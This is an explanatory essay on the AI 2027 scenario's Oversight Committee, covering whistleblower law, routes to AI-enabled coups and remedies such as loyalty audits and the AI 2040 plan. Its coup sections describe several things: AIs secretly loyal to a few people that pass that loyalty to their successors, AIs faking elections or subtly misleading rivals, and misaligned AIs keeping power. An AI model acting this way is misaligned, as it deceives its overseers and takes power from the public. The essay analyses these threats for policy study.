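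A leak becomes less likely as fewer people know the secret. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. A secret shared by 250 people would have a 92 percent chance of leaking within a year (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰), compared with 18 percent for one known only to a 20-member committee. AI makes small groups more practical. Google needed many engineers for Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and for Maven, a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, and employees objected publicly to both. Kokotajlo pointed out that a company with automated researchers would need far fewer people.

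He also explained why a company would want to tell the President early. If the President first heard about a dangerous project from a whistleblower, he might shut it down. But if he was already involved, he would see the whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could help discredit the story. In October 2027 the White House can still blame OpenBrain for the danger, but once officials join the committee, another leak would embarrass them too.

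The threat of a leak works in March 2028 because everyone would understand a secret group rigging an election. It would be much less effective against a small change to the Spec, which could matter more but would be hard to explain in a headline.

### What the law offered a whistleblower in late 2026

In 2024, before he wrote the scenario, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

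OpenBrain has an office in San Francisco, so California law would probably cover its staff. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing serious safety risks when they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The danger must be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, so an AI takeover would qualify. But the law doesn't protect employees who leak to a newspaper, and if the memo about Agent-4 was classified, the person who gave it to the *New York Times* could go to prison.

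SB 53 also requires the largest AI companies to publish safety frameworks that cover risks from internal use. The companies must send the state regular summaries of those risks and report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. A company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so OpenBrain could avoid publishing one for Agent-4 by keeping the model internal, much as it avoids showing its models to Britain.

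Federal law has no general protection for AI workers who report dangers that aren't yet illegal. Employees of defense contractors can report a "substantial and specific danger" to Congress or an inspector general, but OpenBrain could argue that this protection doesn't apply because its OTA isn't an ordinary contract. Federal employees have similar protection, though it excludes many senior political appointees, the officials most likely to sit on the committee.

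Congress was considering several changes in 2026:

- Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law. In June he and Senator Chris Coons offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and extended it to contractors. Both were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues praised them but found three remaining gaps.
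- A House bill from October would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).
- Senator Peters's bill to expand protections for contractors' employees was on the House calendar for November 30, as Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) reported. The House postponed it after a member objected that too few were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).
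- The draft Great American AI Act would make leading developers hire licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. The text didn't force companies to follow the auditors' advice, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

The audits would help most with the problem in AI 2027, because an auditor who visits regularly can find a danger without any insider risking their job. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry coalition, has asked the next Congress to set AI safety standards after Democrats take the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

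The White House, by contrast, was considering much wider use of nondisclosure agreements in federal agencies, according to Wagner (2026) in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*. On November 20 the President ordered contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and to follow White House instructions on what to withhold. The order says agencies should consider ending the contracts of companies that don't comply or barring them from future work, as Will (2026) reported in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Under such an order, the White House could see Congress's questions to OpenBrain about Agent-4 before the company answered and tell it what to leave out.

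### What the committee could publish

SB 53 offers a useful model for handling sensitive details. Companies can remove trade secrets and security information from the documents they publish, but they generally have to describe what kind of material they removed and why. With the same rule, the Oversight Committee could safely publish:

- its members' names, employers and financial interests, and who chose each of them
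- its rules for attendance, ties, removing members and approving orders to the AIs
- the Spec, including the chain of command, and every change within a week (OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar documents)
- each decision to use or stop using a model, with the votes by name and a page of reasons, within 30 days
- monthly test scores for its most capable internal model, without the test questions or training methods
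- the safety case for that model, along with the opinions of outside experts who have security clearances and have tested the model themselves
- any instruction that tells a public model to influence opinions about AI, the government or a candidate
- the number of rule violations that members found in the logs, and what the committee did about them
- the terms of any treaty once the countries have signed it, including promises their AIs made to each other, unless congressional leaders from both parties agree to a delay

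## Whether the committee would give up its power

Publishing the committee's votes and rules would help outsiders judge it but wouldn't make its members obey Congress or the voters. In the slowdown ending, the committee commands AIs that run a growing share of the economy and the military. The AI Futures Project thinks the members could plausibly either hand this power back or keep it permanently.

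### Why control of the AIs is hard power

Hard power is the ability to make people comply without persuading them, by force or by controlling things they need. Rulers have always needed other people to supply it. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse, according to the summary of *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which the research organization Forethought published twelve days after AI 2027. The report argues that advanced AI could end this dependence and let a very small group, or even one person, seize an established democracy.

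AIs that obey the committee wouldn't refuse orders to help it keep power. In the scenario, they design the weapons and direct the factories, and they will operate many of the drones and robots. The committee's hard power is still incomplete in May 2028, when the robot army is much smaller than human armies, but that power grows every month. The AI Futures Project writes that Congress could do little if all the AIs in government, industry and the military opposed it.

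The scenario's short summary calls the good ending an "OpenBrain Committee takeover", although nobody stages a coup. The superintelligence serves the committee and gives its members extremely good advice on furthering the members' goals. They use their power in ways that are largely good for the world, but nobody outside the committee could be confident of stopping them if they chose otherwise.

C. S. Lewis worried about a group like this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, and that if science ever let one generation choose the values of all later ones, a few hundred "Conditioners" would rule billions. The committee has at most 20 members, and the Spec they control shapes AIs that will advise and persuade almost everyone. Lewis's Conditioners have rejected inherited morality and follow only their own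 impulses. The committee's members haven't rejected it, and they could still let later generations rewrite the Spec.

### Four routes to a takeover

A takeover using secretly loyal AIs would be the hardest kind to notice. An executive and a few members of the security team could train an AI to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. They would ask it to build the same loyalty into its successor, and each new model would do the same. The government and the public would come to trust the models and use them everywhere. Once the AIs ran enough of the army and the administration, the plotters could take over.

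The early steps are the riskiest for the plotters, because researchers can still read Safer-1's thoughts. By Safer-3, the researchers depend on another AI to read the model's thoughts for them.

Someone in high office could start more openly. The President could argue that military AIs must obey him because he is commander in chief. If the developers had trained those AIs mainly to follow orders, and had rushed the training on obeying the law, they might carry out any order that wasn't flagrantly illegal. A chief executive at the top of the chain of command could also order the AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. The AI Futures Project thinks this probably wouldn't be illegal, so AIs that obeyed the law might still help.

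A military coup is the simplest route to imagine. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. Once AI-controlled forces are stronger than human ones, such a refusal would no longer matter. A company might also build its own army. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) lists this "self-built hard power" separately from a coup inside the existing military. In February 2028, OpenBrain begins converting car factories to make robots, so it would be well placed to try this.

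The last route is political. A president could replace officials with loyal AIs and, where the law required a human, appoint someone who would do whatever the AI advised. A superintelligent adviser could find the right allies and write the best campaign. The president could deny rivals the same help, or let them have an adviser that subtly misled them. Elections might continue, but the AIs would either fake the results or influence public opinion enough to win without fraud.

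In November 2027, some members of the new leadership fantasize about a takeover, but nobody attempts one. Some have scruples. Others worry that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AIs would betray them, and they would rather not deceive the alignment researchers who are trying to save their lives. Progress on alignment weakens the fear of betrayal by the AIs, because an AI that reliably follows instructions, though safer for the public in one way, would also be more reliable in helping with a takeover.

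If alignment hasn't succeeded, a coup is dangerous for the plotters too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AIs to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control the AIs at the same time. Misaligned AIs could then keep the power for themselves. The comment implies that protecting against human coups would also make an AI takeover harder.

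Smaller attacks might be possible sooner. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Anthropic's Mythos lets fewer people cause serious political disruption, because it makes hacking faster and reduces the expertise required. A small group wouldn't need overwhelming force if it could disable important computer systems at the right moment. The post extrapolates from what the model can do. A group that can cause chaos may also still be unable to govern afterward.

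### Power without a coup

Power could also become concentrated in a few hands while every institution stayed in place. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, explained how in a podcast interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She expects deliberate power grabs to combine with two slower changes. Citizens would lose their economic leverage once AI did all the valuable work, as Carvalho also warned. The world would also change so fast that people would need AIs to tell them what deserved attention, and those AIs might be biased.

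In her example, the United States still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates using big technology companies' AI, which favors politicians the companies like. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the most generous benefits wins, and people accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public believes.

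The scenario's 2029 is uncomfortably similar. Many people live on a basic income, and almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies. The government's superintelligent surveillance system mostly limits itself to real crime. Safer-∞, the constantly updated successor to Safer-4, is good enough at public relations to defuse a lot of dissent. The richest tycoons still rank below the few people who control the AIs.

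Almost everyone loses in Hadshar's story, including many people who are powerful today, but she argues that they may still fail to prevent it. Institutions may react too slowly, and people may not recognize a permanent shift of power until it has happened. War or unemployment could distract them, and high returns on investments could buy off much of the elite. She also said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its late-2025 level. Her argument therefore depends on AI eventually replacing most or all human work, as it does in the scenario.

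### The 2028 election

The committee first has to choose between power and democracy during the presidential campaign. In March 2028, most voters want AI to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is about −20 percent. The Vice President is trailing badly. Safer-3 could run a better influence campaign than the CIA, so the committee could probably decide the election.

The committee's members support different candidates, and they give both major parties equal access to the AI rather than use it to choose the next president. They do this partly on principle and partly because a leaked plot to do so would outrage Congress, the courts and the public.

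By September few committee members support the opposition candidate, but enough still vote to keep the election fair. If one candidate can have the AI write speeches, so can the other. If the President gets advice on handling a crisis, the opposition candidate can get the same advice and try to stop the President from taking all the credit.

Equal access to the AI still favors the President's party, because the President can act on its advice at once while his opponent can only promise to. The secret instructions in the public version of Safer-4 also help the party that has been in charge of AI. Safer-4 negotiates the popular treaty with China, and its copies in government handle the job losses skillfully. The Vice President goes from trailing to leading by five points, and wins easily. Incumbents generally benefit from good news, but here the good news comes from the AI, so a candidate who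 wanted to restrict the AI would have a harder case to make. The agreement doesn't cover independents or smaller parties.

The agreement also depends on very few people. Suppose eight of the 20 members wanted the AI to help only the Vice President. Three more votes would give them a majority. Because the logs are shared, a member couldn't get the AI's help secretly, but a majority could still approve it. Whether the election was fair would then depend on the members without strong loyalties, and on whether the losing side was willing to tell the public.

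### The authors' two futures

After the election, the committee has the hard power but mostly stays out of politics. The AI Futures Project thinks this can't last, because AI is now so cheap that people should be able to find out who really runs their country, and they will demand that power return to democratic institutions. The committee must then either give up its power or use the AIs to end democracy.

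In the hopeful future, some committee members want power to be widely shared and discover that others are plotting. They alert the press or Congress, and Congress demands control of the AIs. The committee is split, so the AIs don't all serve one side, and Congress has real influence. Some undecided members join the democratic side because they don't want to defend the alternative in public. Control passes to Congress and perhaps eventually to the voters. If some legislators then tried to seize it, others might be able to delay them until the next election.

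In the other future, ambitious members decide to fight. They purge their opponents, outvote them or buy them off. Some of their colleagues have done illegal or unethical things while rising to power, and fear that superintelligent investigators would find out if power were more widely shared. Safer-∞ may offer them a nonviolent plan that looks democratic and has almost no risk of failure. This is plausible within the story, since the superintelligences organize a bloodless coup in China in 2030. The winners could probably keep their power indefinitely.

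Outcomes between these futures are also possible. The plotters might give reluctant members a slightly larger share of power, which those members could pass on to more people. The AI Futures Project thinks enough such concessions could produce a significantly democratic outcome, even if some elites remained much more powerful than everyone else.

AI 2027 doesn't predict which future happens, but it says the main struggle most likely took place in 2028, because Safer-4 could already foresee these possibilities. By 2030 the members probably know whether their power is secure, even if outsiders can't tell.

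In a footnote, the AI Futures Project says it would count the committee as subverting democracy if it hid its power by permanently keeping people away from honest superintelligent AI. In 2029, the AI adviser on people's phones tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics", which the story doesn't list. If the committee's power is one of those topics and the restriction is permanent, the committee is already subverting democracy by that definition, even though elections continue as usual.

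### Would a larger group care more about outsiders?

The hopeful future assumes that moving control from the committee to Congress is progress, because a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. This is partly arithmetic. Suppose each powerful person has a 10 percent chance of caring strongly about people outside the group. A committee of 20 would have a 12 percent chance of having no such member (0.9²⁰). Among the 535 members of Congress, the share who cared would almost certainly be between 6 and 14 percent.

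The average is 10 percent in both cases, so the larger group is more reliable but not kinder. Even a 10 percent minority could provide generously for everyone on Earth if members bargain over the resources of space, but it may get nothing if a simple majority takes everything.

The stronger reason to prefer Congress is that voters can remove its members, which gives legislators an incentive to look after Americans they don't personally care about. That incentive does little for the other 96 percent of humanity, who can't vote in American elections.

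### Would the committee stay divided?

A divided committee protects the public only while no faction can get rid of the others. The Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924 shows how such a balance can fail. Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev. He finally turned on Bukharin, and all four rivals died violently.

Members who anticipated this would be more careful about joining a purge. In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analyzed how groups without outside enforcement decide whom to exclude. A simple version of the problem supposes that any majority can expel the rest, and that members want a larger share of power but above all want to survive:

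- Two members are safe from each other, because neither is a majority.
- Three aren't stable, because two can expel the third and then be safe.
- Four are stable. Expelling one member takes three votes, but a group of three would soon shrink to two, so one of those three would be voting for their own removal.
- By the same reasoning, groups of 8 and 16 are stable, and the sizes between them aren't.

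A committee of 20 would therefore expel four people and stop at 16. The remaining members would protect each other out of fear, and there would still be enough of them for serious disagreement.

This protection depends on plotters being unable to trust each other's promises, but superintelligence might make those promises enforceable. The United States and China build an AI, Consensus-1, because neither trusts the other to keep their treaty. Eleven members of a committee could want a similar AI to enforce a deal among themselves, so that they could expel the other nine and divide the power without fearing another purge. The full committee's control over the Spec is supposed to prevent this, but whether it would depends largely on whether the rule requires every member's consent.

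The President's officials make it easier for him to assemble a majority. If the other nine officials on a committee of 20 all vote with him, he needs only one executive's vote.

### Would the AIs obey the law over the committee?

If the AIs put the law first, Congress could take control by passing a statute, and the AIs would enforce it even if the committee ordered them to resist. This would be a stronger protection than a divided committee, because it would work even if every member wanted to keep power.

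The scenario gives little reason to expect the committee to give up its power. The first version of the Spec lists not breaking the law as only one of several vague goals for OpenBrain's model. Later rules rank the committee's orders above those of individuals, but the scenario doesn't specify how they rank against a statute or a court ruling. The committee also controls changes to the Spec, so it could remove a rule about obeying the law.

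A statute limiting the committee's power could also face a veto from the President, who is a member. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. His Vice President succeeds him in January 2029 and could veto it too. In the hopeful future, "Congress demands control", but to get control by statute, Congress would need either those majorities or a president who agrees to give up power.

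Obeying the law also wouldn't settle disputes over what the law is. The AI Futures Project suggests that in a genuine constitutional crisis, military AIs could follow their best interpretation of the law or stay out and leave it to the human military. Staying out is safer if the human forces are still strong enough to affect the outcome. Otherwise, the AIs' neutrality could benefit people who had already taken control of the government.

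*Liberty by Design*, which proposes upgrades to democracy for an age of AI, argues that new laws are necessary but not sufficient. If superintelligence strengthens the executive branch, the institutions that oversee that branch and enforce the law need AI too.

### What could prevent a takeover

The remedies that researchers have proposed protect against different routes.

| Remedy | Works best against | Main weakness |
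|---|---|---|
| Train AIs to refuse unlawful orders | Military coups and open abuse of office | Much of a power grab may be legal |
| Audit AIs for secret loyalties | Secret loyalties | Auditors need tools that the suspect AI didn't build |
| Buy critical systems from several independent companies | Coups and secret loyalties | Fails after a merger |
| Give opponents and the public access to capable AI | Political manipulation | Also spreads dangerous skills |
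| Put independent auditors inside the project | Abuse of office and hidden changes to training | Leaders may ignore them |

Davidson and colleagues recommend most of these measures, but the scenario's merger undermines one of the best, which is to buy the army's AIs from several companies. Suppose three companies each supplied a third of the AIs, and each company's AIs had a 10 percent chance of a secret loyalty. If a coup needed the AIs of two companies, the chance that enough would take part would fall from 10 percent with one supplier to 2.8 percent with three. After the merger in November 2027, the army has only one supplier. The calculation also assumes the companies' risks are independent, and a president could defeat the safeguard by pressuring all three.

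Wide access is harder to judge because some capabilities are safer to share than others. The AI Futures Project suggests sharing certain capabilities so that no faction has much better ones than everyone else, and allowing the most powerful to be used only while many people watch. Hadshar wants Congress, the courts and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the executive branch's. An AI adviser that explains a budget or detects a misleading claim would be fairly safe to share, but the hacking skills discussed in *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* would not be, because each new user is another possible attacker.

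Hadshar is less enthusiastic about audits for secret loyalties because they address only one kind of power grab and could backfire. For example, audits that stopped a chief executive from corrupting the AIs might improve the President's chances of taking control through his office. The committee has the same problem whenever it restrains one side more than the other.

Auditors inside a centralized project would need their own authority. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a team that audits how the project manages risks, and a board of technical experts that Congress authorizes to approve or reject key decisions. Both technical staff and leaders could start an emergency pause. Employees could dispute a safety decision through a representative who kept their names secret, and the process would have to resolve the dispute.

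The proposal also includes a fast channel for warnings, modeled on a US intelligence system called CRITIC. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel to Congress would have helped with Agent-4 and would make a plot inside the committee harder to hide. But all these bodies would be part of one project, and a president willing to break the law could dismiss or ignore them.

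Hadshar therefore doubts that a single national project modeled on the Manhattan Project is a good idea. She prefers something like Intelsat, the international organization that ran communications satellites. An international body would set the rules and hire several competing developers.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project gave its own answer in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. They call it "the least bad plan we currently know of" in the subtitle and think it is plausible enough to aim for.

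In AI 2040, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway increase in AI capabilities, delaying superintelligence by ten years. They use that time to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, and try to keep the process reversible, according to 80,000 Hours. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes several companies and countries slowly building more capable AI. This arrangement has no equivalent of a committee over a single dominant project. Governments decide who may run large numbers of chips, several developers remain, and each superpower checks what the other is doing.

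In *Introducing Plan A*, the checks begin with hardware. The companies and factories that make advanced chips are all in the United States, China or countries under their close influence. The two governments would tell them to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check that they did. Most existing chips are in datacenters too large to hide, and sales records would help trace the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of them.

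The deal in AI 2040 goes further than anything in AI 2027, and people make it while they can still understand what they are agreeing to. In AI 2027, diplomats discuss an agreement in December 2027, and engineers think they could verify one, but neither side acts because neither wants to look weak. Two superintelligences, one of them misaligned, eventually produce a treaty.

### Objections to AI 2040

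The most common doubt about any such deal is that China would cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China has a long record of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing its obligations. It expects AI regulation, particularly on China's terms, to hurt the United States more than China. Inspections partly address the risk of cheating because they don't rely on Chinese promises. They would reveal a violation, but the United States would still need a credible way to respond.

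The hidden 1.5 percent of chips looks less serious. AI 2027 assumes that a secret project with 5 percent of the computing power would do research roughly 5 percent as fast, at least in the short run. At that rate, ten years of hidden work on 1.5 percent of the chips would equal about eight weeks of work on all of them. But Kokotajlo also wants developers to publish their research, and people running a secret project could use it and do much less research of their own. Openness therefore protects against control by a small group but makes cheating more useful.

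Others want a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track chips and restrict dangerous research. Development would resume only when it could proceed without catastrophic risks. Until then, people could keep using today's safe AI. Setting a year for resuming, such as 2040, is easier to explain to voters, but alignment might not be solved by then. Some readers would go further and dismantle the chip industry, but a secret project with 100,000 chips would then be much more dangerous, because nobody else would have a comparable number.

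A reader in the EA Forum's *AI 2040: Plan A* thread suspected that much of the scenario was too "out there" to persuade politicians, who don't know or care about some of its philosophical ideas. The proposal to license and inspect datacenters is much more ordinary, and politicians could support it without accepting the rest.

The plan could also create new concentrations of power. Two governments that license every large datacenter could favor companies that supported them, or shut out political opponents. Foreign auditors would check for hidden chips, but they would have no reason to protect American or Chinese voters from their own leaders. Even with the slowdown, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Several years before superintelligence arrived, most people would therefore lose the economic leverage that Hadshar worries about, and they would have to secure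 lasting political rights before then.
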